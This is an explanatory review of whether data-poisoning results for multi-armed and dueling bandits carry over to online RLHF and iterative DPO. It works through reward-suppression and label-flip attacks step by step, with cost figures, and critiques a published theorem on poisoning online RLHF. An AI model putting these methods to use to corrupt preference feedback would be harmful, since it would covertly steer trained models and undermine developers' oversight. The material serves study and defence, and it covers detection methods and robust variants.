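# Do bandit poisoning results carry over to online RLHF and iterative DPO?

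## How do bandits resemble preference training for language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The multi-armed bandit is an older and much simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only how its own pick turned out. In both cases the feedback determines what the learner does next, so anyone who can alter the feedback can steer the learner, which is a form of data poisoning. Theorists have proved that an attacker can poison bandit learners with very little total change to the feedback. Whether the same is true of language models depends on how closely the two kinds of learning match.

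### Bandits and regret

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler in front of a row of them does not know which pays best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. Each headline is an arm, and showing it is a pull. The site gets feedback only on the headline it shows, so it has to split its rounds between exploring (trying arms it knows little about) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far). The best arm often depends on context, such as where the visitor lives. In that case, the learner sees the context before each pull and has to learn a policy, a rule that assigns arms to contexts.

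In an invented example with two arms, arm A gives one unit of reward 60% of the time and arm B gives one unit 40% of the time. Someone who knew this would always pull A and average 6,000 units over 10,000 rounds. A learner that chooses by coin toss would average 5,000. The difference of 1,000 units is its regret, the total reward a learner loses by not always picking the best arm. This learner loses an average of 0.1 units per round, however long it plays.

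A better learner might pull B 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds and only 300 times in the first million. Each pull of B adds 0.2 units of regret on average, so total regret rises from 40 to 60 while regret per round drops from 0.004 to 0.00006. A learner whose regret per round goes to zero is a no-regret learner, although its total regret may keep growing. Regret in this example grows logarithmically, which *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) notes is the best that any algorithm can achieve. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a logarithmic bound for UCB1, a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The bound gets worse as the arms get closer in value, since near-equal arms take longer to tell apart.

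A no-regret learner almost stops choosing any arm whose feedback looks poor, even if the feedback is false and the arm is good.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Human raters struggle to score a text accurately but can more easily say which of two texts they prefer. The matching bandit problem is the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys this family of problems. Without numerical rewards, regret needs a new definition. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that the best arm would beat the first pick, plus the probability that it would beat the second, minus one. A learner that picks the best arm twice has a regret of ½ + ½ − 1 = 0.

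To get from comparisons back to rewards, most work on RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The model also implies that honest labels are noisy. When the rewards differ by 1, the worse response still wins 27% of the time, so a single falsified label looks the same as an honest label that favors the worse response.

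Bradley-Terry is a convenient approximation, but it cannot represent, for example, people who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove results with and without the Bradley-Terry assumption in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*.

### From labels to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three usual stages of RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to label the better one in each pair, and train a reward model to score responses so that the observed labels are as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model (the policy, π) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

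Left unchecked, the last stage would push the policy towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a reference model π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where x is the prompt and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The weight β sets the price of moving.

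This objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective, for each prompt, into −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy and the first is never above zero, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π*. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

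Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 1%. If that response's reward is 0.5 higher than the other's, the solution raises its probability to 1.6% when β is 1, and to 60% when β is 0.1.

A bandit learner ends up pulling one arm, whereas the optimal policy in KL-regularized preference training gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. Wu and colleagues show that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's probability for any response differs from the reference model's by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

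Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l it is

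−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each training step widens the gap between the winning and losing responses, and pairs that the model currently misranks have the most influence. The gap can widen even when the winning response becomes less likely. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DPO lowered the log-probability of the winning response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the losing response from −43.4 to −443.2. An attacker who falsifies labels to favour a response may therefore succeed mainly in making its rivals less likely.

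### Training once and training in rounds

In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed dataset of labels collected before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with the dueling bandit, where labels arrive as the learner acts. A false label in a fixed dataset can distort the final model, but it doesn't affect which responses people compare next. When training runs in rounds, it can, because the labels change the model that generates the next responses for people to label.

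Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a full recipe for iterative DPO. They split 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000. Within a round, the steps are:

1. The current model generates a set of responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model ranks them, and the best and the worst become a labelled pair.
3. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds.
4. DPO trains the model on the whole collection, with β at 0.1 and the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

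The updated model then generates the responses for the next round. No one labels anything during the loop, because open-source projects usually can't afford human feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational quality, the fine-tuned starting model had a win rate of 10.2%. One-off DPO raised this to 22.5%, and iterative DPO raised it to 31.3%.

Online RLHF keeps an explicit reward model and can update far more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trains on prompts in batches of 64. The current policy samples sixteen responses to each prompt, and two of them, picked at random, go to a rater. In these experiments, the rater is a simulator that Google DeepMind built from a larger model and real human feedback. The 64 choices are used to make a small update to the reward model, which then scores the sampled responses. A reinforcement-learning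 step shifts the policy towards the better responses before the next batch begins.

The same team ran a version that retrained only after every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons) and one that trained once at the end. Their best online method, which also sought out the most informative pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match training once on 200,000. With so few labels, each one has more influence, including any that an attacker has altered.

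Commercial practice has usually fallen between these extremes. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the process weekly, and that Meta combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones for Llama 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process, rarely done in a single pass.

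The reference model that the policy is kept close to also varies. Dong and colleagues hold it fixed throughout, whereas Asghari and colleagues use a moving average of the policy's own recent versions. Xiong and colleagues point out that if the reference is reset to the latest model every round, the small changes allowed in each round add up and the rewards eventually dominate the result.

### Matching the two

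Liu and colleagues treat the training of a language model on preferences as a dueling bandit with contexts, and the terms line up neatly.

| Bandit | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Arm | Response |
| Context | Prompt |
| Pull | Pair of responses sampled from the current model |
| Feedback | Label saying which response won |
| Learner | Training procedure, including any reward model |

Some versions of online RLHF are provably no-regret learners, as many bandit algorithms are. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a loop that collects one comparison at a time, and shows that total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so regret per round goes to zero. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic growth for a similar loop, but they measure regret against the best policy under the KL penalty. Their proof also assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates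 the learner considers, which nobody can check for a real language model.

Developers may not be trying to minimise regret. Liu and colleagues distinguish a chatbot that learns from its own users, where every response should be good, from a project that pays annotators, where only the final model matters. Minimising regret fits the first case well. In the second, developers can keep sampling poor responses as long as the labels are informative, so the system need not abandon a losing response as quickly as a no-regret learner would.

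In both settings, the attacker wants the learner to prefer a particular arm, response or policy, called the target. When feedback consists of comparisons, the attacker's basic move is the label flip, which records the losing response as the winner. The attack cost is the total amount of feedback altered, measured in label flips or, for numerical feedback, in units of reward. The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that the attacker controls or has altered, so 500 flips among 100,000 labels is a rate of 0.5%.

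As the number of labels grows, an attack may need more flips in total but a smaller share of the labels. For example, if an attack needs 100·ln T flips for T labels (the 100 is illustrative), it flips 921 of 10,000 labels, or 9.2%, but only 1,382 of a million, or 0.14%. When the share approaches zero as T grows, the number of flips is called sublinear, written o(T). Timing also matters, because an adaptive attacker chooses each alteration after seeing what the learner has done so far, while other attackers have to fix theirs in advance.

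The question is whether an attacker can make a language model trained by online RLHF or iterative DPO follow a target at sublinear cost, as the bandit theorems would suggest. Five differences could break the correspondence, and not all of them favour the defender:

- A bandit has a short list of arms that the learner can try again and again, whereas the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.
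- Feedback on one arm of a simple bandit reveals nothing about the others, whereas a reward model carries the lesson of one label over to responses that nobody has compared.
- A bandit learner can switch to any arm for free, whereas the KL penalty charges a policy for moving towards responses that the reference model finds unlikely.
- Bandit learners usually update after every round, whereas language models often train on thousands of labels at once, which leaves an adaptive attacker few chances to react.
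- Bandit theory typically gives the attacker access to all the feedback, whereas a dishonest annotator controls only a small part of the labels.

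## Why is it so cheap to poison a bandit?

An attacker who wants a bandit learner to favour a bad arm can leave that arm's rewards alone and lower the rewards the learner sees from every other arm. The attacker then has to intervene only when the learner picks one of the other arms, which is rare because they look bad. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into attacks on two standard algorithms and proves that they need to change the rewards very little in total.

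### The attack, round by round

The attacker sits between the world and the learner, for instance at the step where a news website matches clicks to the headlines it showed. A round runs like this:

1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The world produces a reward, and the attacker sees both the arm and the reward.
3. If the arm is the target, the attacker passes the reward on unchanged. If it is any other arm, the attacker first subtracts something from the reward.
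4. The learner updates its estimate of the arm with the reward it received.

The attack succeeds if the total amount subtracted is sublinear in T and the learner pulls the target arm in all but o(T) of the T rounds.

In the earlier two-armed example, arm A has an average reward of 0.6 units and arm B has an average of 0.4. An attacker who wants the learner to prefer B can subtract 0.4 from every reward A produces, which lowers A's apparent average to 0.2. B now looks better by 0.2, the same margin by which A is really better, so a learner that would have pulled B 300 times in a million rounds pulls A about 300 times instead. The attacker's changes total 0.4 × 300 = 120 units, 80 of them in the first 10,000 rounds, when the learner pulls A 200 times. The learner's true regret rises from 60 units to about 200,000.

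The attacker could also have added 0.4 to every reward from B. B would again look better by 0.2, and the learner would behave in much the same way, but the attacker would have to change the reward in each of the 999,700 rounds when the learner pulls B, for a total change of about 400,000. Jun and colleagues note that raising the target's rewards is always inefficient, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target almost every round.

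### Why the cost is logarithmic

The proof is easiest for an attacker who knows the true average reward μ_i of every arm. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. Let arm K be the target and choose a small margin ε > 0. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts

d_i = max(μ_i − μ_K + ε, 0).

Every other arm now has an apparent average of at most μ_K − ε. To the learner, this is an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm by at least ε. Let N be the number of times the learner pulls an arm other than the target.

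- Each such pull adds at least ε to the learner's regret in the altered problem, so the expected regret is at least ε·E[N].
- The learner's guarantee says that its regret is at most C·log T, so E[N] ≤ C·log T / ε.
- The attacker pays at most d_max, the largest of the d_i, for each such pull, so the expected cost is at most d_max·C·log T / ε.

The constant C depends on the arms but not on T, so the cost is O(log T), or at most a constant times log T. The target arm gets all the other pulls.

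This proof assumes nothing about the learner except its regret bound. If the bound is some other sublinear function R(T), the same three steps show that the attacker's total corruption is at most d_max·R(T)/ε, which is also sublinear. Theorists call a problem attackable if sublinear total corruption is enough to make any no-regret learner follow the target.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) extends the argument to bandits whose rewards need not follow a fixed distribution. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows as T^a, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards also grows as T^a, as long as the target arm's rewards stay a fixed distance above the worst possible value. A learner with a better regret rate can therefore be attacked with less total change, because it spends fewer rounds on the arms whose rewards the attacker has to alter.

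### Attacking without knowing the averages

Real attackers don't know the arms' true average rewards, and guessing is risky. Jun and colleagues show that subtracting one fixed amount from the rewards of all the other arms works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between any arm's average and the target's. If the amount is smaller, some other arm still looks best and the learner settles on it, while a much larger amount changes the rewards more than necessary.

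Their solution is for the attacker to keep a private record of the rewards before alteration, which the learner never sees. After n rewards from an arm, its true average lies, with high probability, within

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n)·log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) )

of the recorded average. Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are, K is the number of arms, and δ is the chance that the statement fails for some arm at some point. When the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough to hold that arm's apparent average 2β below the target's, with β computed from the number of target pulls so far. The margin is doubled because the target's average might be too high by β now and too low by β later. Even then, the target stays ahead.

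The first attack targets ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the best average so far but sometimes pulls one at random, less often as time passes. The attacker's total change to the rewards is roughly the sum of the gaps times log T, plus a term that grows as σK√(log T). The second term arises because the attacker doesn't know the arms' true averages, and it becomes small relative to the first as T grows. In a simulation with two arms, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack.

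UCB, the second algorithm, adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n) to the average of an arm it has pulled n times by round t, so that it keeps trying neglected arms. The attacker has to lower the other arms' apparent averages enough to outweigh this bonus. In simulations of 10 million rounds, the learner pulled the target in all but two rounds, compared with 156 pulls without the attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, because one large early subtraction has a lasting effect. In a run of T rounds, an arm that UCB has pulled once has a bonus of at most 3σ√(log T), so UCB won't pull it again if its average is that far below the target's. For σ = 0.1 and 10 million rounds, the attacker has to subtract 1.2 units on top of the real gap between the two arms.

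*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) makes this trick work without knowing T in advance. The total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only as √(log T), and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. The same trick fails against ε-greedy, which keeps pulling arms at random however bad they look, so the total change must be at least a constant times log T.

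### When rewards have limits

An attacker can make one enormous subtraction only if rewards can take any value. It can at most change a click to no click or flip a preference label. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Their attacker reports a reward of zero whenever the learner pulls any arm other than the target.

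This still takes only O(log T) corruption, and no attack on UCB can succeed with a lower order, because UCB pulls every arm at least log(T/2) times regardless of the rewards. That is about 13 pulls in a million rounds. Logarithmic corruption is therefore the right benchmark for bounded feedback.

Limits also mean that promoting a poor target takes more poisoning. If the attacker can't push the other arms' rewards below zero, the target's apparent lead can't exceed its own average reward. The bound that Rangi and colleagues prove is proportional to one over the square of that average, so it is 100 times higher for a target that averages 0.04 than for one that averages 0.4.

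If the target's rewards are close to the minimum, the attacker must also push the target up. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) find that an attacker who plants fake records before the learner starts then needs on the order of T^(2/3)·(K·log T)^(1/3) of them. This is still sublinear, but not negligible. With two arms, yes-or-no rewards (σ = ½) and a million rounds, the leading term of their formula is about 59,000 fake records.

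### When the attacker doesn't know the algorithm

Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives a single attack that works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the learner is running.

Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker estimates how much better than the target that arm could plausibly be, and subtracts that amount from the reward. The estimate is the difference between the two arms' recorded averages, plus β for each arm. It is too large at first, but the excess shrinks as the record grows. The total subtracted is O(log T), as in the oracle attack, with an extra constant for each arm.

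In their simulations, this general attack had to change rewards by slightly more in total than the tailored one against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB. Knowing the algorithm can therefore greatly reduce the changes an attacker has to make, but the attack can succeed without that knowledge. Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm is robust to an attacker who sees each pull before altering its reward. Some algorithms are robust to attackers who must commit to their alterations before seeing the pull.

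When the attacker lowers an arm's rewards by varying amounts, those rewards no longer come from one fixed distribution. To detect this, Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose that the learner compare an arm's average reward at different times and raise an alarm if the averages differ by more than chance would explain. They prove that an attack that reliably controls UCB or ε-greedy is very likely to set off this alarm if the first arm pulled is much better than the target arm. The results above, in which small total changes to rewards are enough, therefore assume a learner that never checks whether its feedback is consistent over time.

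### The same attack with label flips

Preference labels are comparisons, so the closest match to RLHF is an attack on a dueling bandit. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Bandit*, analyse an attack on Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), a widely used dueling-bandit algorithm. RUCB counts the wins for every pair of arms. If it has compared arms i and j n times by round t, it gives arm i an optimistic win rate against j of

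u_ij = (share of the n comparisons that i won) + √(α·ln t / n),

where α controls how much the algorithm explores. An arm is a candidate only if its optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other arm. Each round, RUCB picks a candidate and pairs it with the arm that has the highest optimistic chance of beating it.

Losing often enough to a single opponent disqualifies an arm, so the attacker only has to make each rival lose to the target. When the learner compares the target with a rival, the attacker sees the result and flips it if necessary, so that the target wins with a chosen probability p̃ above ½. The attacker leaves all other comparisons alone and doesn't need to know any of the true win probabilities. Once every rival has dropped out, RUCB compares the target only with itself, so the attacker has no more results to flip.

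Lyu and colleagues prove that a rival drops out, with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, after

n = ( √(α·ln T) + √(½·ln(1/δ₂)) )² / (p̃ − ½)²

comparisons with the target. The first square root outweighs the algorithm's optimism and the second allows for bad luck. The denominator depends on how far the forged win rate is above an even contest. To bound the number of flips, they multiply n by (p̃ − p)/(1 − p), where p is the target's true probability of beating the rival.

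Suppose the learner runs for a million rounds with α = 1, and the attacker accepts δ₂ = 0.05. The target really beats the rival 40% of the time, and the attacker forges a win rate of 90%. The two square roots are √13.816 = 3.717 and √1.498 = 1.224, so

n = (3.717 + 1.224)² / 0.4² = 24.41 / 0.16 = 152.6,

which rounds up to 153 comparisons. The factor for flips is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6, which gives at most about 127 flips for this rival.

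The real number should be lower, because the attacker has to flip 5/6 of the target's losses, and the target loses only 60% of its comparisons. An attacker who flips only losses would flip half of the 153 results on average, or about 77.

Applying the same formula to other run lengths shows how slowly the cost grows:

| Rounds | Comparisons until the rival drops out | Flips, at most about | Flips as a share of rounds |
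|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 114 | 94 | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 153 | 127 | 0.013% |
| 1 billion | 209 | 174 | 0.00002% |

Forging only a slight advantage for the target raises the bound on the total number of flips. With a forged win rate of 60%, the attacker flips fewer results per comparison, but the rival takes 2,442 comparisons to drop out, so the bound rises to about 814 flips. If the target wins every time, the bound falls to 98. Comparisons also avoid the problem with worthless targets, because each flip gives the target a win and its rival a loss.

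With K arms, the target has K − 1 rivals, so the attack takes O(K ln T) flips in total. The learner also compares rivals with one another before it discards them. There are about K²/2 such pairs, so the theorem guarantees that the learner chooses the target in all but O(K² ln T) rounds. The comparisons between rivals delay the attacker's success but require no flips.

With ten arms, the target has nine rivals. The chances of failure add up over these rivals, so the attacker has to set δ₂ at 0.05/9 to keep the total at 5%. Each rival then takes 178 comparisons and up to 148 flips, which makes at most about 1,330 flips in total. The 36 pairs of rivals take at most about 12,400 more rounds. In the remaining 98.6% of the million rounds, the learner compares the target with itself.

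The experiments are small and synthetic, but they agree with the theory. Lyu and colleagues ran RUCB with ten arms for 500,000 rounds, with the weakest arm as the target. Its true win rate against the best arm was 5%, but the attacker forged one of 95%. The number of flips grew in proportion to ln T and also rose with the number of arms and with α. The team then designed a more robust variant, AA-RUCB.

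### What the proofs take for granted

The low costs depend on five conditions.

- **The learner abandons losing arms.** This is what stops the bill from growing. If the two-armed learner pulled a random arm in 1% of rounds forever, it would pull A at least 5,000 times in every million rounds. At 0.4 units each, the attacker would pay 2,000 units per million rounds without end, and the cost would no longer be sublinear.

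- **The learner updates after every round.** An alteration changes the learner's behaviour at once, so a few early ones save the attacker from having to make many later. A learner that fixed its choices for 10,000 rounds at a time would keep pulling A until the next update, however bad A already looked.

- **The learner treats arms separately.** If arms share parameters, lowering the rewards of A can also drag down the estimate for the target, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that in some linear problems no sublinear attack can force the target.

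- **There are few arms.** The attacker has to discredit each rival, and the learner has to sort through all the pairs. With the numbers used above, the bound on rounds spent comparing rivals with one another passes one million at 78 arms. Beyond that point, the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of a million rounds.

- **The attacker can alter any outcome after seeing it.** The proofs let the attacker step in every time the learner tries a rival, and set the result at will. In Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, the attacker can only swap the learner's chosen arm for another. The cost is still logarithmic, but the attack fails if the target is the worst arm, because no swap can make a rival look worse than that.

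Bandit theorists themselves have called the last condition unrealistic. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers on a restaurant app but can open fake accounts. Their attacker can only add fake records with permitted values to the genuine feedback.

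The amount of poisoning needed remains sublinear in the number of rounds, because UCB avoids an arm with n records and a low enough average reward until about round exp(n·δ₀²), where a larger δ₀ requires a lower average. With δ₀ = 0.5, 56 records keep an arm out for about 1.2 million rounds. Even this weaker attacker can add a record about any arm at any time, whereas an annotator can judge only the pairs that the developer sends.

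## Has a cheap attack been proved for online RLHF?

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) contains a published theorem that comes close. It proves that an attacker who rewrites comparisons can make an online RLHF learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice, and it bounds the number of comparisons the attacker has to alter. However, that bound is as large as the bound on the total number of comparisons the learner requests, so it does not show that altering a vanishing share of labels is enough.

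### A learner that asks for few comparisons

The attack targets the preference-to-reward interface (P2R) from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023). Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms need a numerical reward for each trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. For a language model, a trajectory would be a prompt with a complete response. P2R converts human raters' comparisons into numerical rewards that such an algorithm can use.

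P2R first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a baseline. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that still fit the feedback. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, there are three possibilities:

1. If P2R has already put a number on τ, it returns that number.
2. If the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀, it returns a value they agree on.
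3. Otherwise, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts τ's share of wins into a reward difference, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

Wang and colleagues prove that the number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how many trajectories the algorithm runs. So the algorithm may continue for millions of episodes after the last human answer.

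### The forged reward

The attacker chooses a deterministic target policy π†, which always takes the same action in the same state. Let T† be the set of trajectories that this policy can produce, and let r* be the true reward, which lies between 0 and H for an episode of H steps. The attacker wants the learner to believe in a different reward:

r†(τ) = r*(τ) if τ is in T†, and r†(τ) = 0 otherwise.

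As in the bandit attacks, the attacker leaves the target's reward unchanged and makes everything else appear to have zero reward. It can only do this through comparison results, because it can't give the learner rewards directly. When the learner compares a target trajectory with the baseline τ₀, the attacker passes on the answers unchanged. For any other trajectory τ, it replaces the answers with random draws in which τ wins with probability σ(−r*(τ₀)), the rate at which a trajectory with zero reward would beat the baseline. That rate is 27% if the baseline's reward is 1, and 50% if it is 0.

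The redrawn answers obey Bradley-Terry with r† in place of r*, so the learner faces an ordinary, consistent problem with the wrong solution. The forged win rates stay the same throughout training, so a check for drift over time, like the one Wang, Wang and Wang proposed for bandits, would not detect the attack.

### From forged answers to the target policy

The proof first shows that the target policy is optimal under r†, because only target trajectories receive any reward and no policy produces them more often. If m is large enough, each share of wins is close to its expected value, so P2R recovers r† with a small error. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates such errors then finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy π̂ whose value under r† is within ε of the target policy's.

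Two policies can have similar values and still behave differently. Yang and colleagues therefore also state a theorem that the total variation distance between π̂ and the target policy is at most ε/H. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of trajectories.

This last step claims too much. Being within ε of the target's value implies that

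Σ P(τ|π†)·(1 − π̂(τ))·r*(τ) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the target trajectories and π̂(τ) is the probability that the learned policy takes all the actions in τ. To get from here to ε/H, the proof sets r*(τ) to its maximum, H, on every target trajectory, arguing that the inequality holds for any reward function. But the learned policy changes with the reward function, so a bound derived for one reward function need not hold for another. Besides, a target that always earned the maximum would already be optimal, and nobody would need to attack.

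A weaker version does follow. If r_min is the lowest true reward of any target trajectory, the distance is at most ε/r_min. In a one-step problem with ε = 0.1 and a target whose true reward is 0.2, this bound is 0.5 instead of 0.1. If r_min is above zero, the attacker can still bring the learner as close to the target as desired, but a target with a low reward requires a smaller ε. The bound on attack cost grows with 1/ε², so for a given distance it also grows with 1/r_min². Rangi and colleagues found the same inverse-square dependence for bandits with bounded rewards.

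### What the bound on the cost means

Yang and colleagues define the attack cost as the number of comparisons whose result the attacker changes. They prove two upper bounds:

cost ≤ m·C(ε, δ) and cost ≤ Õ(d_R² / (ε²α²)).

- m is the number of times people compare each queried trajectory with the baseline.
- C(ε, δ) is the number of trajectories the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best.
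- d_R is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward functions. Roughly, it counts how many trajectories can still surprise a learner that knows the rewards of all the earlier ones. For a table with a separate reward for each action in each state, it is about the number of entries.
- α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. Where the slope is small, even a large difference in reward barely changes the win rate, so measuring it takes more comparisons.
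- Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The first bound covers the worst case, in which the learner queries every trajectory and the attacker changes every answer. The second relies on P2R querying at most d_R trajectories, with m roughly proportional to d_R/(ε²α²). Strictly, ε here should be the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, which is smaller by a factor of about H in tabular problems.

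Both bounds give the attack cost of reaching a fixed accuracy, not a bound in log T. Halving ε quadruples the second bound. UCBVI-BF, the tabular algorithm in the paper's experiment, needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε² to reach accuracy ε. If accuracy keeps improving at that rate over T trajectories, the second bound grows linearly in T, whereas the bounds in the bandit theorems grow sublinearly.

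The second bound also matches the total number of human comparisons P2R needs, which Wang and colleagues prove is Õ(d_R²/(α²g(ε)²)), where g(ε) is the tolerated reward error. These theorems therefore don't rule out that the attacker has to change a large share of all the answers. For bandits, by contrast, Ma and Zhou prove that o(T) total corruption is enough over T rounds of feedback, and they give a matching lower bound for attackers who don't know the learner's algorithm.

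The difference arises because P2R stops requesting feedback once it can predict the rewards, which leaves much less honest feedback to dilute the forgeries. With a bandit learner, honest feedback on the target arm keeps arriving, so the altered share shrinks. In practice, online RLHF usually collects new labels in every round, which is closer to a bandit, but the theorem does not cover such a loop.

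### The grid-world test

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on an 11×11 grid. In each episode, the agent starts in the centre and takes five steps. It has five actions, with average rewards of 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. The chosen move happens with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent makes a random one. The target policy always moves down, the action with the lowest average reward. The baseline is a move down from the centre.

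Without an attack, the learner moved right in 97.7% of 25 million steps, but under attack it learned to move down. The number of trajectories the attacker had to alter grew sublinearly. Results were averages over five runs.

This growth is measured against the number of trajectories run, not the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues don't report the share of comparisons altered, but it can be estimated from their settings. The baseline is worth 0.2, so a move to the right beats it in 65% of comparisons before the forgery and 45% after. The attacker redraws the answers at random, which changes about half of them. If the learner queries all five actions equally often, and four are off target, the attacker changes about 41% of all comparisons. An attacker who flipped only as many wins as necessary could produce the same win rates by changing about 11%. Neither share falls as training continues,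 because the learner has stopped requesting comparisons.

The test also uses a simpler setting than the theory. Episodes last five steps, but people compare single actions, so the horizon for feedback is 1. Since the reward depends only on the action, the task resembles a five-armed bandit repeated at every square. Comparing whole five-step episodes would lower α from about 0.197 to 0.0066 and raise 1/α² almost 900-fold.

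Even for single actions, the theory assumes a very large amount of feedback. If the unspecified constant in the formula for m is 1, the test's settings (d_R = 605, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01) give about 28 billion comparisons for each action at each square. That is about 20,000 times the number of new comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

### How far this is from a language model

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail, or are doubtful, when the learner is a language model:

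- There is no KL penalty. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) does analyse attacks with such a penalty, but only on fixed datasets.
- The experiment has no language model. The learner keeps a table of states and actions, and the proof needs an algorithm with a known guarantee on how many trajectories it takes to learn.
- The attacker can rewrite every comparison, and knows for each trajectory whether the target policy could have produced it.
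- The attacker knows the baseline's true reward. If the target policy couldn't have produced the baseline, the proof also requires the baseline to be worth exactly zero. Otherwise the forged answers would make it lose to an identical copy of itself more than half the time.
- The learner's set of candidate reward functions has to include the forged one. A deterministic target policy gives one response to each prompt, so the forged reward would be zero for every other response, even one that differs by a comma. A reward model that scores similar texts similarly may be unable to represent this.

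The paper's own defence, R-P2R, relaxes the third condition by limiting how many comparisons the attacker can change for each trajectory.

### No round-by-round attack on a language model yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later proof of a round-by-round attack on online RLHF or iterative DPO. There also appears to be no experiment in which an attacker poisons successive rounds of a language model's preference training and adapts to what the model has learned. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) reviews the literature and cites only the 2025 paper for attacks on online RLHF.

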